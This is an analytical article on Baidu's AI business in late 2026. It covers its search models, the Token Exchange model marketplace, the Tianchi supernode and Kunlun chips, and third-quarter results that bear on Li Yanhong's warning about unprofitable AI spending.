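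Lightning saves money through sparse attention. In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with all the tokens before it, which takes about 200 million comparisons for 20,000 tokens of search results. If the model instead picked at most 2,000 earlier tokens to compare with each new one (an invented limit), it would make about 38 million. Attention is only part of the model's computation, so the total saving is smaller. Baidu says that sparse attention and adjustments for its Kunlun chips together cut the cost of running Lightning by at least 30%, 魏 and 鲁 reported. For the video model, Baidu claims costs 50% below the industry's.

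These two models illustrate Li's principle that models and applications should develop together. Search engineers knew what was too slow or expensive, and the model team built the models to meet their needs. In 2023, Li criticized developers for training yet another general model without a clear use for it, a criticism that doesn't fairly apply to Lightning. To that extent, the principle answers the charge that he warns others against building models while building them himself.

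Li's case for applications over models doesn't explain ERNIE 5.5 Flash nearly as well. Baidu promotes Flash for coding, 3D modelling, office work and writing, a list that would fit almost any new general model. According to National Business Daily, Li said at Baidu World that the industry was both raising the limits of what models can do and making them useful in real work. He said Baidu would keep investing in more advanced foundation models as well as optimising models for applications.

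Baidu could have adapted a competitor's open model for search, so the principle strongly supports adapting a model but only weakly supports training one from scratch. Even Wang Ying told Li that a model's abilities set only the minimum for a product. Beyond that, she said, it matters whether the product completes the task well and how little this costs. ByteDance seems comfortable using other companies' models. On the day of Baidu's launches, it added Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek to Doubao's office product, according to Yicai.

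One possible reply is that Baidu can make its own model run faster on its own chips. Its engineers used ERNIE Evolve, an automated research system, to speed up Flash on the Kunlun P800. They set the target and decided which parts of the code the system could change. The system proposed changes, ran the tests and recorded the failures, including one change that made generation 14% slower. Baidu says the best version was about 6.2 times as fast as the starting point in tests designed for quick responses. But engineers can tune an open model from DeepSeek for Kunlun chips in the same way.

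ERNIE does give Baidu some protection. If competitors stopped publishing their best models or changed the terms, Baidu would still have a model for its search engine. That is a sensible reason for a large company to train its own model, but it has little to do with applications, and a hundred other Chinese developers could have given the same reason in 2023.

### The Token Exchange

Baidu now runs a marketplace, which it calls the Token Exchange (词元所) in English (Baidu, 2026), where customers can compare and buy access to many of those developers' models. According to Ziniu News, it had about 40 models when Baidu formally launched it on 12 November, including DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM, MiniMax and ERNIE. Its many suppliers include the models' developers and companies that run other developers' models.

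It deals with the resellers Li has complained about. A customer who pays for a good model can't easily tell whether the answers come from it. A dishonest reseller could send the requests to a smaller, cheaper model and keep the difference. Even honest suppliers vary a lot. 财新网 cites tests by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI services, in which two suppliers ran the same GLM model on the same task. One took about 9 minutes and cost $0.48, while the other took about 49 minutes and cost $0.41. The cheaper one is fine for work that can run overnight but too slow for a customer waiting in a chat.

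Baidu runs the exchange in four steps:

1. *Checking at entry.* Baidu checks the supplier's qualifications and tests the model's abilities, speed and availability. It also compares the model's "fingerprint" with the genuine one. In general, this kind of check looks for patterns in a model's answers that a substitute would find hard to copy.
2. *Monitoring.* A reseller could pass the entry tests with the real model and swap it a week later. Baidu therefore makes regular spot checks and monitors live requests.
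3. *Rating.* Baidu scores each supplier on service quality, whether it delivers what it promised, security and legal compliance, and its commercial conduct. It turns the scores into a credit label, keeps a public record and warns users when a supplier's credit falls, as 杨 explains in *百度世界大会2026* (2026).
4. *Buying and switching.* The customer compares prices, success rates and the delay before the first token arrives. After connecting its software once, it can switch to another supplier without rebuilding the connection, according to 金融界's *百度模型服务平台“词元所”上线，汇集42款大模型* (2026).

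In the last step, the customer chooses which supplier handles its requests. Accounts of the exchange describe easy switching between suppliers but don't mention automatic routing of each request to the best one. A company that wants a fast supplier by day and a cheap one at night would have to set that up itself.

Baidu says the exchange handled more than 50 million requests and 700 billion tokens a day during its first month. That is about 14,000 tokens per request, far more than a short question and answer would use, so much of the traffic probably comes from agents or long documents. On the day of the formal launch, more than 100 additional suppliers applied to join and more than 1,000 customers connected.

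Li compares the Token Exchange to a stock exchange and calls it neutral, but Baidu runs the market, rates the sellers and is itself a seller. If ERNIE and GLM performed equally well, Baidu would earn more from a customer who chose ERNIE. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told 中国商报 that the exchange could give Baidu more control over how users reach models, and that it remains an open question whether the exchange can be fair. The public credit record should help, especially if outsiders can repeat Baidu's tests.

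The exchange, a marketplace for tokens, belongs with infrastructure rather than applications. Baidu's AI Applications category is for products with "specific use cases", as Capacity quotes it, and the exchange has none, because its customers might use the tokens to write contracts or make cartoons. 魏 and 鲁 describe it as the part of Baidu's system that circulates tokens between the models that produce them and the agents that consume them.

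The exchange therefore doesn't follow Li's advice to work on applications, though it may help people who do. Application makers can find cheaper suppliers and are less likely to pay for a fake. Baidu also collects a service fee when they choose a competitor's model, according to 财新网, so it no longer needs to have the best model to profit from model sales. This is a clever response to ERNIE's weaker position, but the exchange doesn't solve the problem Li described in Shenzhen, because a company can buy genuine tokens at a fair price and still use them for work that earns nothing.

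The exchange could help some small data centres that have computing capacity to sell but no way to reach customers, provided they can run a model well enough to pass Baidu's tests. Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee at China's industry ministry, told Ziniu News that China has too much general computing power for now but too little of the advanced kind that AI needs. Helping small data centres find customers would make some existing capacity less likely to stand idle, which would modestly reduce the risk of a bubble.

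### Tianchi and the Kunlun chips

Baidu is also preparing to add much more capacity with the Tianchi 1024, a "supernode" that connects 1,024 AI chips so closely that they can work almost like one very large computer. A big model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers spread it across many. Those chips have to exchange results constantly, and slow connections leave them waiting for data instead of computing.

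Baidu plans to offer Tianchi commercially in 2027. It says one system can support training a model with 5 trillion parameters, about 18 times the size of ERNIE 5.5 Flash, and that customers can connect systems into clusters of more than 10,000 chips. A company that only wanted to run today's applications would have little need for this capacity. Tianchi may well be good for inference too, but Baidu clearly also expects somebody to train much larger models.

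The chips come from Kunlunxin. Its M100, already on sale, emphasises performance for the price. The flagship M300, due in 2027, improves computing power, memory and connections between chips. Kunlunxin expects to follow it in 2028 with chips based on a new design, the N architecture. Li says Baidu has delivered more than 30 Kunlun clusters.

Cheap chips fit Li's advice reasonably well. An agent that uses 14,000 tokens at every step is only worth buying if those tokens cost very little, and Chinese companies can't buy the most advanced foreign chips. The M100 may therefore help applications more than another chatbot would.

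The chip release schedule is harder to reconcile with his warning. If the chips last five years, whoever buys a Tianchi system in 2027 will need paying customers until about 2032. Kunlunxin plans to sell a newer design a year later, and if it does the same work for less, the owner of the older system will have to lower its rental prices to keep customers. Baidu's newer chips could therefore make the equipment it sells or rents out in 2027 take longer to pay for itself, even if demand for AI holds up.

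## Where Baidu's AI revenue and spending go

Baidu published its results for the third quarter of 2026 on 16 November, the day before Li's warning. Its AI revenue had grown by more than a third in a year, but its applications brought in no more money than before.

### Infrastructure supplied all the growth

The figures for 2025 come from Baidu's own release, and 第一财经 reported those for 2026.

| Revenue in billion yuan | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Change |
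|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cloud Infra | 4.2 | 8.2 | +4.0 |
| AI Applications | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0 |
| AI-native Marketing Services | 2.8 | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| All three | 9.6 | 13.2 | +3.6 |

AI revenue rose by 3.6 billion yuan. Infrastructure revenue rose by 4.0 billion, while the other two categories together fell by 0.4 billion. This raised infrastructure's share of AI revenue from about 44% to 62%.

A year earlier, the accounts fitted Li's view much better. According to Baidu's annual results, infrastructure's share fell from 55% in 2024 to just under 50% in 2025 because revenue from AI-native Marketing Services quadrupled, from 2.4 to 9.8 billion yuan. When Li described his inverted pyramid in November 2025, Baidu's application revenue was growing faster than its infrastructure revenue. Baidu was then calling the marketing services a "second growth curve", but their revenue has since fallen by 15%.

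Infrastructure growth rose from 50% in the second quarter of 2026 to 94% in the third, 杨 reported. GPU cloud revenue grew by 191%, but Baidu doesn't publish the amount in yuan. Management told investors that GPU cloud, Kunlunxin and model access sold through Qianfan together make up more than half of AI Cloud Infra, according to 科创板日报's *百度Q3电话会* (2026). AI Cloud Infra therefore includes at least some of Baidu's chip business and covers all three layers that Li places beneath applications.

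Qianfan's token revenue from outside customers grew even faster, by 1,159%, though from a small base. Caixin reported that the research firm IDC estimates Chinese customers spent 10.6 billion yuan on access to models in the first half of 2026, about 47% of it on language models, and ranks Baidu fourth among sellers of language model access. Fourth place means at most a quarter of that market, so Baidu took in at most about 1.25 billion yuan from it in those six months, while AI Cloud Infra took in about 7.4 billion in the second quarter alone.

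### Cloud revenue replaced advertising revenue, but not its profit

Baidu's total revenue was 30.8 billion yuan, 1% less than a year earlier. Online marketing revenue, excluding iQIYI, fell by 22%. Phoenix Finance's *百度三季度收入持平利润大降* (2026) points out that growth in cloud revenue roughly offset that decline.

Profit is harder to compare because Baidu wrote off 16.2 billion yuan of assets in the third quarter of 2025. Baidu went from a large reported net loss to a small net profit, but its adjusted profit measures fell. Those measures exclude the write-off and items such as employee share awards.

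| Billion yuan | Covers | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | Whole group | 31.2 | 30.8 |
| Online marketing revenue | Without iQIYI | 15.3 | 11.9 |
| Net profit as reported | Whole group | −11.2 | 1.4 |
| Adjusted net profit | Whole group | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Adjusted operating profit | Without iQIYI | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Operating cash flow | Without iQIYI | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Capital expenditure | Without iQIYI | 3.4 | 7.3 |
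| Free cash flow | Without iQIYI | −1.9 | −4.7 |

(Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure.)

Adjusted operating profit is probably the fairest measure of Baidu's main business because it leaves out gains on investments. It fell 24% in a year. It fell 56% in a single quarter, from 3.8 billion yuan, even though cloud revenue kept growing.

The main reason is that Baidu keeps less of each yuan it earns from computing power than from advertising. An extra click on an advertisement costs Baidu almost nothing, while each extra computing customer needs chips and electricity. For every 100 yuan of revenue outside iQIYI, Baidu had 47.3 yuan left after direct costs in the third quarter of 2025 and 39.4 yuan a year later.

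A rough calculation suggests that Baidu earned little gross profit on its added revenue from outside advertising. According to ifeng, search advertising has had a gross margin of more than 70% for many years. At 70%, the 3.4 billion yuan drop in advertising revenue would have cut gross profit by 2.4 billion. Baidu's gross profit outside iQIYI fell by only about 1.8 billion, so everything else must have added about 0.6 billion. Revenue from everything else rose by about 3.7 billion, so Baidu kept about 16 fen of each extra yuan as gross profit. The true figure could be higher, because Baidu also paid more to bring visitors to its sites, which would have reduced the margin on advertising.

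Selling and administrative expenses, which rose by 19% in one quarter, may bear more directly on Li's warning. Baidu attributes most of the increase to expected credit losses, which are provisions for bills that customers may never pay. If those customers are companies that rented computing power they can't afford, what Li fears has already begun on a small scale, but they could equally be advertisers in a weak economy.

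### The computers that lost 16.2 billion yuan

The 2025 write-off was an impairment, a loss a company records when it no longer expects an asset to earn back its value in the accounts. When an analyst asked about it on the earnings call that November, Baidu's chief financial officer, He Haijian, said the company was quickly buying the latest AI computing equipment. He said it had also reviewed the equipment it already owned, and some no longer met "today's computing efficiency requirements", according to StatementDog's *百度 (BIDU) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*.

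The loss was more than four fifths of AI Cloud Infra's 2025 revenue. Revenue from renting out AI chips grew by 128% in the same quarter, so disappointed customers can't have been the main cause. The old machines lost value because newer equipment did the work more efficiently. Li's warning concerns what happens when customers leave, but the owner of a data centre can lose a lot of money even if they stay.

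An impairment also makes later profits look better. Suppose a company buys servers for 100 million yuan and spreads the cost over five years, at 20 million a year. After two years, the servers are still worth 60 million in its accounts, but it now expects them to bring in only 24 million. It writes off 36 million and charges 8 million a year for the remaining three years, so its profit in each of those years is 12 million higher than it would have been without the write-off.

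Baidu's adjusted profit excludes the write-off but includes the savings from lower depreciation afterwards. If the assets it wrote off had four years left on average (an assumption for illustration), its costs are now about 1 billion yuan a quarter lower. Its adjusted operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was only 1.7 billion yuan.

### From asset-light to asset-heavy

Li said in Shenzhen that AI is turning internet companies like Baidu from asset-light businesses into asset-heavy ones. According to China Youth Daily's *李彦宏：智能组织建设有三原则* (2026), he also said that technology companies' growing need for capital and infrastructure gives companies with different resources new reasons to work together.

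Baidu's capital expenditure more than doubled in a year, to 7.3 billion yuan, and it had been even higher in the second quarter, at 11.4 billion. Over those six months, Baidu spent more on servers, chips and buildings than AI Cloud Infra took in. (Some of the equipment serves Baidu's own search engine and models, so cloud customers don't have to pay for all of it.)

Baidu is borrowing to pay for part of this. Phoenix Finance calculates that Baidu's bank loans rose from about 25.8 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to about 51 billion at the end of September. The recorded value of the premises and equipment it rents rose from 9.3 billion to 25.3 billion. Baidu doesn't say what it is renting, but data centres are an obvious guess.

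Baidu had 276.6 billion yuan in cash and investments, enough to last more than 14 years at the third quarter's rate of outflow.

Research and development spending, by contrast, fell 7%, according to ifeng. In the third quarter of 2025, Baidu spent about one and a half times as much on research and development as on capital equipment. A year later, the ratio had reversed. This doesn't prove that Baidu is neglecting applications. They require programmers far more than buildings, so spending on them will always look small next to spending on data centres. But programmers' pay is a large part of research and development spending, and Baidu doesn't disclose how much of it goes to applications.

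Baidu's customers, by contrast, are supposed to own fewer assets. Li told Baidu World that an intelligent organisation can operate with few assets of its own, 财新网 reported. A company that rents its computing power from Baidu leaves Baidu with the risk that the chips will become obsolete.

### The critics' case

ifeng's headline says that Baidu is "still working for computing power". On this view, Li preaches applications while his company lives off the layers that he calls worthless without them.

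The charge of inconsistency is weaker than it sounds, because a company can think an industry is unbalanced and still sell what customers are buying. Li complained in 2025 that the lower layers were taking most of the industry's money, and Baidu's accounts now fit that description. The accounts do weaken his forecast that applications will eventually pay better, since Baidu's results have moved away from it over the past year.

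Baidu's own applications are a more serious problem for Li. In September 2026, the share of Baidu Wenku and Baidu Drive's daily users who used AI features was 60.7% higher than a year earlier, yet revenue from AI Applications was flat. The extra use required computing power but brought in no extra revenue, which is close to what Li criticizes at other companies.

Baidu also has unusual advantages: its own chips and foundation model, hundreds of millions of users, and a chief executive who has recommended applications since 2023. If it can't make more money from AI applications, readers may reasonably doubt that a hotel group or an insurer will.

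Part of the trouble may be specific to Baidu. Wang Yuanlei reported in *李彦宏坐镇，年轻人冲锋，老将离场* (2026) that people close to the company think it has focused too much on technology and been too slow to sell it. ByteDance has done much better. The article cites reports that its model business had reached $4 billion in annual recurring revenue by July, more than the other large Chinese model companies combined. Not all of that revenue comes from applications, but it suggests that Chinese customers will pay for AI.

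Li asked in Shenzhen whether companies earn more than before. Baidu, which uses AI itself and runs 37,000 agents a day, does not. Its revenue and adjusted profit are both lower than a year ago. Its advertising would probably have declined even if Baidu had not used AI, since its users have other places to ask their questions. Baidu might be earning even less if it had left its search engine unchanged.

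### Longer contracts and faster payback

Baidu responds that infrastructure is becoming a better business. Management said AI Cloud Infra's profit and profit margin both rose from the previous quarter and from a year earlier, and that it is earning back its investment faster.

This can be true even though Baidu's overall margin fell. Suppose Baidu keeps 70 fen of each yuan of advertising revenue and 20 fen of each yuan from everything else. Advertising was 62% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025, so Baidu would keep 51 fen of each yuan overall. A year later, advertising was down to 48%. Even if Baidu now kept 25 fen of each yuan from everything else, its overall margin would fall to about 47%.

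However, Baidu doesn't publish its cloud business's profit or payback period. The impairment lowered the business's costs, so it probably accounts for some of the improvement in the cloud margin over the year. It can't easily explain the improvement since the second quarter, because Baidu had already written off the old equipment by then.

Better use of existing chips is probably a large part of the explanation. Baidu's management told analysts that the cloud had grown mainly by making fuller use of computing power it already had, according to DoNews' *百度：资本支出将严格聚焦于AI能力，AI云收入增速将保持在80%以上*. Goldman Sachs also links the cloud's better results to higher utilisation.

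That sort of improvement has a limit. A company that owns 1,000 chips and rents out 600 can rent out another 300 for little more than the cost of the electricity. Once all 1,000 are in use, it has to buy more chips to rent out more. Baidu plans to speed up new investment in 2027, so the payback period may stop shortening when the new equipment arrives.

Management also expects AI Cloud Infra revenue to keep growing by more than 80% year over year for the next few quarters. The category took in 5.8 billion yuan in the last quarter of 2025, so the forecast implies at least 10.4 billion in the last quarter of 2026. Reaching that would take a 27% rise from the third quarter, more than double the third quarter's 11% growth.

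Baidu's best evidence is its contracts with GPU cloud customers. The three largest customers by contract value all signed for several years when they renewed in 2026, and one of the new contracts is six times as long as the one it replaced. More customers are also paying in advance, and according to 中国商报, Baidu says its customers are more varied than before. Advance payments protect Baidu better than long contracts do, because a customer that goes bankrupt can stop paying on a contract more easily than it can recover money it has already paid.

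These customers had already tried the service and chose to commit for longer, which is the kind of renewal described in the second section as evidence against Li's fear. But rents for computing power were rising when they signed, so some may simply have wanted to secure the price. A company that expects to need computing power for years may sign a long contract in a rising market, whether or not it has found a use that earns enough to cover the rent.

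### Giving up advertising income for AI search

Baidu attributes its falling AI marketing revenue to a difficult economy, changing competition and its own decision to put users' experience of AI search before short-term income.

Baidu had already planned the last of these by November 2025, when Luo Rong, who ran its search and app business, told investors that the change was necessary for Baidu to stay competitive and would "inevitably" put pressure on revenue and margins for a time. But people who saw AI results were making 6% more searches, and agents for advertisers were bringing in more than 25 million yuan a day.

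Baidu lost about 104 million users in a year, even as it gave up income to keep them. Giving up income now can be sensible if a company keeps its users and earns from them later, and Baidu might have lost users even faster without AI search. But so far its accounts show the plan's cost and no visible return. Phoenix Finance notes that Baidu has given no date for when advertising revenue will stop falling.

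On the same call, He said he expected the third quarter of 2025 to be a low point for margins. Baidu's adjusted operating margin outside iQIYI rose from 9% to 15.2% by the second quarter of 2026, but then fell to 6.8%, below its level in the third quarter of 2025.

### Investors were not persuaded

Baidu's shares fell 5.37% in New York on 16 November, after the results came out. In Hong Kong the next day, they fell 5.78% to HK$70.90, their lowest closing price in five years and 46% below where they ended 2025. Li gave his speech after the fall in New York, so it can't have caused that fall.

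Baidu's third-quarter revenue was almost exactly what analysts expected, and its adjusted operating profit was slightly above their estimate, at 1.71 billion yuan against 1.67 billion, according to 凤凰网's *百度第三季度营收308.1亿元 核心AI新业务收入132亿元* (2026). The number of users was disappointing. Phoenix Finance cites a Reuters report that some investors also worried that Baidu's models lag behind those of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi.

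That worry is hard to reconcile with the idea that models matter less than applications. With a weaker model, Baidu could lose search users and token sales on Qianfan, and investors apparently think it will.

By a rough measure, investors were paying almost nothing for Baidu's search engine, cloud, chips and robotaxis combined. At HK$70.90 a share, the company was worth about HK$194 billion, or roughly 167 billion yuan. It had 276.6 billion yuan in cash and investments. Subtracting its 51 billion in bank loans and the 57 billion in notes it owed a year earlier leaves about 169 billion yuan, about the same as its market value.

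Shareholders may doubt that they will receive the cash. Baidu had returned $373 million to them through share buybacks in 2026, about 1.5% of its market value, and expected to announce its first dividend by the end of the year. Much of the remaining cash could go into data centres. It is hard to argue that Baidu's shares are overpriced, even if other AI shares may be.

### Do Baidu's customers make money?

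Baidu's accounts show what customers pay for computing power but not what they earn by using it, and Li's warning depends on those earnings. If Baidu's new revenue comes from customers whose agents cover their own costs, its infrastructure growth is a sign that applications are succeeding at other companies, but the growth is a reason to worry if customers are paying with investors' money or unused staff budgets.

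Shen Dou, who runs Baidu's cloud business, told investors that some companies have moved AI from trials into their main operations, so they now need computing power all the time. Customers in the car industry nearly doubled their spending with Baidu in the year to the third quarter of 2025.

In the same quarter, the number of Baidu's customers in embodied AI (AI for robots and similar machines) rose from 20 to 35. Li said they included nearly all the major companies in China. Robot makers may one day be very good customers, but they are still waiting for the breakthrough Wang Xingxing hopes for, and they have to rent computing power for training long before it comes.

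Baidu doesn't name its three largest GPU cloud customers. If they are banks running thousands of agents, their long contracts are strong evidence that AI pays, but start-ups training models would depend on their next round of funding to honor such contracts.

Baidu also spoke to executives in finance, manufacturing and energy over the past year and found that quite a few companies that had once used tokens freely had begun to tighten their budgets, according to a sponsored article on 财新网. Higher prices may be one reason. In IDC's figures for the first half of 2026, spending on access to models rose by 889% but the number of tokens rose by only about 433%, so customers paid 86% more per token on average. Some of that increase probably reflects a shift to video, which costs more to generate.

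Total spending still grew almost tenfold, so increases at other companies far outweighed the cuts. Li would want to know whether the companies that cut spending or those that raised it had checked their results.

### Does the warning help Baidu's sales?

Li's warning suits part of Baidu's business. A manager who hears that most companies gain nothing from AI may want help to do better, and Baidu offers agents, engineers and a marketplace for cheaper tokens. The sponsored article opens with Li asking why a company's token bill keeps rising while its profit doesn't, then presents Baidu's products as the answer.

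But the warning could hurt the part of Baidu that is growing. If customers became more cautious about buying computing power, Baidu could lose sales in the category that supplies 62% of its AI revenue. Baidu also announced in January 2026 that it planned to list Kunlunxin separately, and talk of a bubble is unlikely to raise a chip company's share price. If Li cared only about the next quarter's sales, he might have said only that demand was excellent.

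Li's warning was uncomfortable but carried little risk for Baidu. He told companies to look for better uses of AI, and none of the reports mention him telling them to rent less computing power. A customer who takes his advice may well buy more from Baidu.

Li's financial interest is a good reason to check his claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. The surveys of executives would have had the same results if he had never spoken. His interest matters more where there is little outside evidence, as with his explanation that companies have failed to reorganise.

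Li could believe his own warning even though Baidu is borrowing to build data centres, because a cloud company can have good reason to build even if it thinks the industry is building too much. If only Baidu held back, its customers would rent from Alibaba, and the total amount of computing power might be much the same. Asking customers to pay in advance and sign for several years is what a careful company would do in that position, because it shifts more of the risk to them.
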